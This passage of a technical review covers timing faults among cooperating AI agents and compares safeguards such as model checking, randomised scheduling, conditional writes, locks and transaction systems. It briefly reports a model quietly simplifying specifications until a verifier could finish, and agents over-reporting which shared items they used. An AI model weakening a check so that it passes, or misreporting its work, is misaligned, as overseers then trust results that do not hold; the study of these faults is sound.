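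According to *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), fewer people use TLA+ because it is hard to turn an ambiguous description into exact mathematics. Language models can now do some of this work. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions of 48 tasks for three to seven agents. For each task, the model wrote rules for how the agents would take turns, hold locks and send messages. TLC searched those rules for faults, and the language model used each counterexample to repair the rules.

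Of the 48 sets of rules, 30 passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. Each successful check took less than a minute, even for a model with 7.7 million states, in which seven agents were writing a survey paper together. In that model, TLC found that the coordinating agent could finish while another was still revising its part, leaving three more agents waiting forever. The language model made no mistakes in the nine tasks that used only locks. All the faults came from messages combined with retries, choices or multi-step exchanges.

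Xia and colleagues then compared repaired rules with unrepaired ones in 270 runs with real agents. The agents got stuck in 31.1% of runs with the unrepaired rules and 14.1% with the repaired ones. They still got stuck in some runs with the repaired rules because they received the steps as instructions and did not always follow them in order.

TLC also checks only the conditions it is given. Here, the conditions were that the agents never all get stuck, that two agents never hold the same lock, and that no lock or unread message remains at the end. In the account-deletion example, the plan could meet all of these conditions even if agent B deleted every account before agent C warned the owners. The team would have to add "no deletion before the notice" as a condition, so they still need the worksheet to work out what to check.

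### What a proof about a model leaves open

A model can also differ from the system it describes, as Amazon's engineers discovered after the DynamoDB outage. Xia and colleagues found that when TLC took too long on the hardest tasks, the language model sometimes simplified the rules until the check could finish. The result was valid for the simpler rules, which left out some of the choices and retries that the task called for.

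Language models add another difficulty because they can respond differently to the same input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that this breaks the assumptions of classical model checking, and describes an extension that checks whether a condition holds with at least a given probability. Xia and colleagues instead list the choices an agent can make at each point, such as approving a draft or asking for revisions, and TLC follows all of them. This method doesn't require probabilities, but it covers only the listed choices.

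Khan used a tool called Verus to prove that working code for detecting the four anomalies meets its specification. Given a record of what agents have read and written, each detector reports every case that meets its definition and nothing else. The detector for causal cascades uses a looser definition, because an ordinary record may not show which work somebody withdrew. It flags any value that an agent read but no surviving write produced, including harmless values that were there from the start.

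This is a strong result, since a team doesn't have to wonder whether the detector itself has a bug. But its scope is narrower than "verified detection" might suggest:

- **The detectors need a record of a run.** They find faults that have already happened. If a dangerous order did not occur in that run, the record will not contain it, so a clean result says little about the next run.
- **The record has to be complete.** If a colleague changes a file and nothing logs it, the detector can't take the change into account.
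- **The definition may not match the harm.** Many stale generations, including most of those in Khan's editing workflow, don't affect any decision.
- **The model is simpler than real software.** It assumes that all of an operation's changes to the shared store take effect at the same moment.
- **The proof rests on other software.** It relies on Verus and its library being correct. The wider set of proofs also relies on two assumptions about how the code represents names and empty values, and on three unproved statements about how locks behave.

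### Randomised scheduling

The last approach tests the real program instead of a model. Programmers have long done this by running the program thousands of times under heavy load and hoping that its threads run in an order that exposes a bug. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes a more reliable method, in which a scheduler uses a small number of random choices to decide which thread runs next.

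The method depends on a bug's depth, the smallest number of order constraints that is enough to trigger it. The bug in the account-deletion plan has depth 1, because it only requires that the deletion come before the notice. The fault in the Kubernetes run has depth 2, because agent A must list the services before B creates the copy, and B must read the version before A repairs it.

For n threads, a total of k steps across all of them, and a bug of depth d, the scheduler works as follows:

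1. It gives the n threads a random order of priority.
2. It picks d − 1 random points among the k steps.
3. At each step, it runs the thread with the highest priority that is not waiting for something.
4. When the program reaches one of the chosen points, the scheduler moves the thread that is running to the bottom of the order.

Burckhardt and colleagues prove that each run finds the bug with a probability of at least

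1 / (n × k^(d−1))

The formula follows from the random choices. The thread that must be delayed at the start gets the lowest priority with probability 1/n, and each of the d − 1 chosen points falls on the right step with probability 1/k.

The Kubernetes run is small enough to check by hand. With two agents, four steps and a depth of 2, the guaranteed minimum chance of triggering the fault is 1/(2 × 4) = 1/8. There are two possible orders of priority and four points where the priorities can change, which gives eight combinations. The fault occurs in the two combinations where the scheduler switches agents right after the first step, whichever agent started, so the actual chance is 1/4. This is higher than the guarantee because the guarantee covers the worst case, and many bugs, including this one, can be triggered in more than one way.

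For three agents with five steps each, n is 3 and k is 15. If the runs are independent, the chance of finding the bug in 100 runs is at least 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the guaranteed minimum chance for one run.

| Depth of the bug | Guarantee for one run | Guarantee for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 1/45 | 89% |
| 3 | 1/675 | 14% |

The method works well on ordinary software. In three of the six programs where the researchers measured success rates, a million runs under heavy load never triggered the known bug. The randomised scheduler triggered it in 70%, 16% and 0.2% of runs, all well above the guaranteed rate. Testing tools that control the order of threads are now common, and *REINS* (2026) explores whether an AI agent could guide that ordering. One obstacle it lists is agents' incomplete understanding of how threads interact.

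The method is harder to apply to AI agents, because its guarantee assumes that the same program runs on the same input every time. An agent may choose different steps in each run, and some of its plans may not contain the fault. If only half the plans contain it, the guarantee for a bug of depth 2 falls from 1/45 to 1/90 per run, and the probability of finding it in 100 runs falls from at least 89% to at least 67%. The number of steps also varies, so the team may set k too low, in which case the scheduler will never switch agents late in a long run, or too high, which weakens the guarantee.

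Time is the other obstacle. At ten minutes each, 100 runs take almost 17 hours, and the team must restore every file, database and service to its starting state before each run. The scheduler must also control everything that affects the order of events, including when outside services respond. The team can simulate these services, but then it tests only the delays and failures that the simulation includes.

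A faster option is to record the agents' tool calls once and replay them in different orders without calling the language model. Each replay takes seconds, and the input stays the same, so the guarantee applies to the recorded calls. This suits faults such as lost updates, where the calls themselves cause the damage. It is less reliable when a new order changes what an agent reads, because the agent might then have acted differently. If a replay fails after such a change, the team should rerun the agents from that point to see whether they make the same mistake.

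## Protections while the plan runs, and what they cost

Checks before a run can't catch every timing fault, so software can also guard a plan while it runs. The table lists the simplest measures first.

| Measure | Hazard it removes | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Interleaving between agents | The tasks run in the wrong order, or an outsider interferes | Time |
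| Separate files for each agent | Lost updates | An agent relies on an old version of another's file | Dividing the work in advance |
| Separate copies, merged later | Interference while agents work | The changes merge cleanly but don't work together | Merging and testing |
| Conditional writes | Lost updates | The agent relied on something the write doesn't mention | Work repeated after a refusal |
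| Fused tools | Most of the delay between two calls | The model decided before the fused call began | Building the tools |
| Locks | Changes between reading and writing | Agents wait for each other forever | Waiting |
| Optimistic retry | Results that rest on stale reads | An agent keeps having to start again | Discarded work |
| Transactions | Half-finished work and premature irreversible actions | Somebody described a tool wrongly | Describing every tool |
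| Notify and repair | Stale reads and writes in the wrong order | The model misjudges a notice | Describing tools and making them reversible |

### Keeping the agents apart

If agents run one at a time, none can act between another's read and write. The next agent still needs current facts. According to Lyu and colleagues, it either inherits the previous agent's up-to-date record or starts with an empty one and reads everything again.

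Running agents one at a time to keep them from interfering with each other takes longer. In ten test workloads with two agents each, Lyu and colleagues found that unprotected parallel runs were about 1.5 times as fast as serial ones. The speedup was less than double because a pair finishes only when its slower task does. With twenty agents, running them one by one would usually mean giving up a much larger speedup.

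Giving each agent its own files to write prevents lost updates without slowing the agents down. But agents still read each other's files, and the Kubernetes run failed even though its agents wrote to different services. The team also has to know in advance what each agent will write, which is difficult if agents plan as they go.

In the *S-Bus* experiments, Khan measured how often agents with separate sections rely on old versions of each other's work. Four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing its own section and reading all four. Without further protection, 590 of 639 saves (92%) came from an agent that had read an outdated version of another section. The rate was high because all four agents kept writing at the same time.

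Khan did not measure whether those 590 saves made the designs worse. In another test, on programming tasks, a language model judged all 600 outputs coherent, whether or not the software checked for stale reads. Stale reads may have done little harm there, or the judge may have been too lenient to detect a difference.

Separate copies go further, because each agent works on a private version of everything, but merging them can cause problems. Git, the usual tool for code, compares files line by line. In the earlier example of the renamed helper function, it would report no conflict, but the merged program would fail. Tests can catch this, though Yang and colleagues point out that by then both agents have spent time working from incompatible assumptions.

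Simple rules can automatically merge some changes, such as additions to a list whose order doesn't matter, but they can't combine "use PostgreSQL" with "use DynamoDB". A language model can try, but Khan found the results unstable. When GPT-4o-mini merged the same 45 pairs of conflicting texts twice, the two versions shared fairly little wording in two thirds of cases. This is only a rough measure of disagreement, because different wording can have the same meaning. Merging also took a median of 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for rejecting one change and having the agent retry.

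### Writes that fail if the data has changed

A conditional write includes the version of the item that the agent read, and the service accepts the write only if that version is still current. Web servers have had a standard way to do this since 1999. The server sends a version tag with each item, and the client returns the tag when it saves. Suppose agents A and B both read version 3 of a document, and A saves first, creating version 4. B's save still carries the tag for version 3, so the server rejects it instead of overwriting A's work.

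This protects only the item the agent writes. It would not have stopped the outdated migration script in Khan's Django example, because only the database description had changed.

S-Bus closes this gap for reads that pass through it. It sits between the agents and their shared data and does the following:

1. It records every item an agent requests, with the version it delivered.
2. When the agent saves something, it compares all the recorded versions with the current ones.
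3. If another item has changed since the agent read it, it refuses the save.
4. The agent reads the new version, revises its work and saves again.

In the data-pipeline test, S-Bus accepted no saves with an outdated recorded read. Each run had about 16 accepted saves and, on average, between 14 and 16 refusals, so agents made almost two attempts for each accepted save.

A refusal helps only if the agent revises its work. Khan also tried software that fetched the current version of an item but did not make the model rewrite its text. The final result was as corrupt as with no protection, because the text was still based on the old version.

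Ordinary databases can do the version check as well as S-Bus. Khan ran the same kind of workload on S-Bus and on two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis. In 809,710 attempted saves, none of the three accepted a save that the check should have stopped. A team that already keeps its shared state in such a database may only need to include with each save a list of everything it depends on.

### Working out what an agent has read

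That list is hard to make because an agent can use something it read much earlier without requesting it again. In 8,400 recorded steps, only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared items reached S-Bus as read requests. The others came from the conversation so far. S-Bus therefore keeps its log for the whole session, and with the earlier entries included, the log covered 99.8% of the references.

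Khan tested whether agents could report what they used by having them list the shared items behind each change, then checking a sample of 400 pairs of a step and an item. A language model judged that 32% of the reported uses had not happened, and a human judged that 49% had not. Both judges gave a clear yes or no on only 93 pairs, and they agreed on 96.8% of those.

These error rates measure over-claiming, where an agent lists an item it did not use. If the software relied on such lists, it would refuse many saves because of changes to items the agent never used. The rates do not count items that an agent used but left out. Those omissions would be more dangerous because the software would miss real conflicts.

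The over-claiming doesn't support Khan's conclusion that S-Bus covers less than 70% of genuine uses. If the log contains 99.8% of the reported uses and half of those reports are false, it still contains nearly all the true ones. Only unreported uses could lower the coverage much, and the over-claim rates don't measure those.

### Fused tools and rewritten requests

Lilienthal and Hong tried to shorten the check-to-use gap with fused tools. A fused tool combines two calls, such as reading a list of channels and sending a message, so that the model doesn't generate anything in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

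Shortening the gap between reading and acting does not always give the agent newer information to decide with. In one published log, an agent has to post employees' hobbies on the company website. It reads a web page, writes the post and proposes to publish it. The monitor then replaces the publishing call with a fused tool that reads a page and publishes. The agent wrote the post from the first reading, so the second cannot affect it.

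A fused tool prevents this fault only if it compares the two readings or includes the condition itself, as in "delete this account if nobody has used it for twelve months". The service must also perform the check and the action atomically.

Lilienthal and Hong also had a language model rewrite users' requests. For example, "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" became a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66, and no safe plan became vulnerable. The researchers attribute the small effect to the requests being so specific that they left little choice of tools. Better wording also can't help if no available tool checks and acts in one operation.

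With the monitor, rewriting and fused tools together, 8% of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls that agents actually made) had a vulnerability, down from 12%. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain how the 12% fits with their own labels, which mark 56 of the 66 tasks (85%) as vulnerable.

The 12% may count only what the monitor flagged, since it detected about 8 of the 55 vulnerable plans, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, the fall to 8%, or about 5 out of 66, might only mean that the monitor flagged fewer faults. The figures are too unclear to show that the combined measures made a third, or any other share, of the vulnerable runs safe.

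### Locks and optimistic retry

Under two-phase locking, the standard method in databases, a program takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes. Several programs can hold a shared lock on the same item at once, but an exclusive lock blocks all other locks on it. In the version Lyu and colleagues tested, each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes its whole task.

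To prevent conflicts, an agent has to hold its lock from the read through the write. In the paper *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had four agents cancel retail orders or change the delivery addresses. Locks that covered one call at a time left 4.91 conflicts per run, barely fewer than the 4.97 with no protection, because other agents could act between the read and the write. A lock on the whole workflow prevented every conflict but made 75% of the tasks wait.

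Holding locks for a long time also causes deadlocks. Suppose agents A and B have both read a price list and a budget, so both hold shared locks on the two documents. If A then tries to change the price list and B tries to change the budget, each has to wait for the other to finish. The software breaks the deadlock by stopping one agent, undoing its changes and restarting it. Agents often search widely before they act, so they hold many shared locks and deadlock more easily than ordinary programs.

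Yang and colleagues list smaller locks as an option, such as locking one function instead of a whole file. More agents can then work at once, but the system has to track more locks.

In optimistic retry, each agent works without locks and keeps its changes private until the end. The software then checks whether anyone has changed what the agent read. If no one has, it applies the agent's changes; otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again.

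This works well when conflicts are rare, but most attempts fail when many agents write to the same item. In Khan's *S-Bus* tests, four agents writing to one item needed a limit of 8 attempts each to have a 95% chance of success, and 32 agents needed a limit of 28. Agents with separate items needed one attempt. The software's default limit of 5 was too low for more than eight agents on the same item.

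### Transactions that wait before acting

Neither locks nor retries solve the problem of an e-mail that has already gone out. Atomix groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction and decides for each call whether it can happen at once or must wait. A developer assigns each tool's effect to a class:

| Class | Example | When it happens | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel reservation | At once | Atomix cancels it |
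| Bufferable | A change to data in memory | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | A confirmation e-mail | When the transaction commits | Atomix never sends it |

Committing a transaction makes its effects final. Suppose an agent using Atomix books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation e-mail. The reservations go through immediately, so the agent receives real booking numbers. The e-mail waits in a queue, and the agent is notified that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail.

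Before a transaction can commit, the software that coordinates the agents seals it, which means that every outstanding call has returned, failed or stopped and the transaction may no longer read or change anything. Without the seal, Atomix could check a list of resources that was still growing.

Atomix then checks whether earlier conflicting work could still arrive. Each transaction has a number that gives its place in the order, and each resource has a frontier, a counter that shows how far the work on it has progressed. A transaction with number e may commit only if

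frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or may change

Suppose transactions 7 and 8 involve the same customer order. The coordinating software may raise the order's frontier to 8 only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches the order has committed or failed, so transaction 8 waits for transaction 7. If transaction 7 changed the order after transaction 8 had read it, Atomix aborts transaction 8, which then retries with the new data.

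Cancelling the hotel is an example of compensation, which has limits. Another customer may have found the hotel full in the meantime, and the hotel may charge a fee. Some actions also destroy the information needed to reverse them, so tools in Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, prepare the reversal before acting. For example, a tool saves a copy of a database before deleting it. Compensation can also fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensations fail, 43 of 600 transactions left effects that had not been undone. Atomix reported all 43, so an operator could have dealt with them.

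Even with Atomix, a transaction that contains two irreversible actions can be left partly complete. If it sends a payment and then an e-mail, the payment may succeed and the e-mail may fail. Atomix can retry the e-mail and report the failure, but it cannot guarantee that two unrelated outside services will either both act or both do nothing.

### How well Atomix worked

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery from failed calls by having GPT-4.1 handle customer-service tasks for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state of the workflow and runs it again, finished 16. The other six methods finished at most two each.

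The difference between 17 and 16 could easily be due to chance. A larger comparison, with 114 runs each and a fault rate of 10%, was also a statistical tie, at 58.8% for Atomix and 53.5% for checkpoint replay. A team that only needs to recover from failed calls has no clear reason to prefer Atomix.

Atomix's advantage over the other methods also depends on how faults occur. When faults came in bursts of three instead of independently, Atomix finished 20 of 30 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent with no transaction protection. Real outages often come in bursts, so the first test probably overstates the benefit for many applications.

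The methods differ more clearly in the e-mail test. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which a workflow should have stopped before sending its message, for example because it had failed or an alternative plan had been chosen instead.

| Method | Wrong e-mails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
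| Lock, log and undo | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the e-mail tool in the wrong class | 300 |

The researchers also tested each of the seven versions with 500 valid e-mails, and all seven delivered every one, so Atomix did not avoid mistakes by sending nothing. Compensation failed because nobody can unsend an e-mail, and checkpoint replay failed because it sometimes resent e-mails.

Two simpler methods did as well as Atomix once the developers had written code for the e-mail tool. The researchers argue for Atomix because it needs less of this code, about 17 lines per tool compared with about 50 for the reserve-and-confirm method and 30 for the one with locks and a log.

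Those 17 lines have to be right. In another test, listing too few of the resources a tool touches led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Listing too many caused no conflicts but can make agents wait unnecessarily. The lists contain much the same information as the table of reads and writes from a pairwise review, so a team could use one to check the other.

### Telling an agent what has changed

Locks and retries treat every conflict alike, even if the change has no bearing on the agent's plan. CoAgent instead tells the agent about the change and lets the model decide what to repair. It works as follows:

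1. Before the agents start, the software puts them in an order. They all run at once, but the final result should match that order.
2. When an agent reads an item, it receives the version that includes changes by agents before it in the order and leaves out changes by agents after it.
3. Most writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent's and the order matters, the software undoes the later write, applies the earlier one and restores the order.
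4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software adds a notice to the later agent's record.
5. The later agent decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
6. An action that nobody can reverse waits until all earlier agents have finished.

CoAgent sends notices of changes only from earlier agents to later ones, which prevents endless loops of corrections. Suppose x and y are both 8, agent 1 must set x to half of y, and agent 2 must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each then notified the other, agent 1 would change x to 2, agent 2 would change y to 1, and they would go on halving forever. In CoAgent, only agent 2 receives a notice. It changes y to 2 and stops, leaving x at 4, the same result as running agent 1 and then agent 2.

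Lyu and colleagues compared this method with four others on ten workloads. They took five office tasks and five Kubernetes tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a second task to conflict with each one. They ran each method ten times on each workload, with DeepSeek v4 flash as the model. A run passed if its result matched what running the two tasks one after the other, in either order, would produce.

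| Method | Pass rate | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Interruptions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Reference | 1 | 1 | None |
| No protection | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Two-phase locking | Far above no protection | 1.04 | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic retry | Far above no protection | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
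| CoAgent | About 5% below serial | 1.4 | 1.15 | Notices only |

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a run costs. On these workloads, optimistic retry took longer than running the agents one after the other and used 83% more tokens. Locking saved almost no time. CoAgent kept most of the speed of unprotected parallel work and used 15% more tokens. In the Kubernetes case, CoAgent took 32.8 seconds, compared with 53.1 for locking and 63.7 for optimistic retry.

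CoAgent depends on the model to judge how a notice affects an agent's task, and in 5 of the 100 trials it judged wrongly. Lyu and colleagues assume that these judgements are correct when they prove that the result is serializable. With 100 trials, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If it is 5% per collision and the errors are independent, a job with ten collisions has a 40% chance of at least one wrong judgement.

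The researchers expect stronger models to make fewer such errors, which is plausible but untested. Where a wrong result would be serious, a team could use CoAgent's notices for most of the work and a conditional write for the important step. The service would refuse that step if the data had changed, regardless of how the model responded to the notice.

CoAgent also works only if each tool's reads and writes are known, so agents can't use an unrestricted command line. A separate agent, which may inspect the system but not change it, builds suitable tools on request. Over 71 Kubernetes tasks, it built 25 tools, and all 12 that changed something had a working way to undo the change. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute this gain to the tool list, which guided agents towards likely faults, so the gain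 isn't evidence that the timing protection works.

### Why estimates of the cost differ

Khan reports much lower costs for similar protections. In 900 sessions with GPT-4o, a form of optimistic checking had no detectable effect on average cost. A more sensitive comparison of matched sessions showed about 8% more tokens in one of the three workflows. Locking added no measurable cost in two workflows but added 62% in the third, ticket triage. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, locking added 124% to the cost of triage.

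The workloads explain much of the difference:

| | Lyu and colleagues | Khan |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents collide | Every pair of tasks has a built-in collision | From almost never to every session |
| What agents read | Often a whole cluster or a wide search | A few named entries |
| What a conflict costs | The agent repeats its whole task | The agent loses or repeats one short operation |

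Khan's low cost figures also partly reflect unfinished work. In the editing workflow, both protections discarded the reviewer's change in every session. The model had already generated the change by then, so each session cost about as much as an unprotected one. The protections would have looked more expensive in a comparison of cost per completed job.

A separate experiment by Khan avoids this problem because agents had to regenerate refused work. It used GPT-4o-mini in 155 matched sessions and varied how many agents competed for how many entries. The extra tokens rose in a straight line:

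extra tokens = 0.1% + 108% × abort rate

The abort rate is the share of operations that the software refused. Retrying uses more extra tokens as conflicts become more common. At an abort rate of 10%, the formula gives about 11% more tokens, and at 50% about 54%. At 93%, the highest rate in the experiment, it gives roughly 100%, close to the 83% that Lyu and colleagues measured for optimistic retry. The two studies count aborts differently, so the match is only approximate, but their results no longer seem to contradict each other.

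The evidence on how much time these protections add is weaker. Khan ran 270 sessions each with GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.2, and found no slowdown beyond the normal variation in model response times. But those sessions used simulated tools and triggered aborts at fixed rates, so agents did not hold real locks while others waited. Lyu and colleagues measured real waiting and found that it cancelled nearly all the benefit of working in parallel.

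A team can estimate the work lost to refused writes by running its own plan several times with conditional writes, counting the refusals, and noting how much work each one discards. If a refusal discards one paragraph, even a fairly high refusal rate may be acceptable. If it discards an hour of investigation, the team should divide the task into shorter transactions, use notices, or run the agents involved one after the other.
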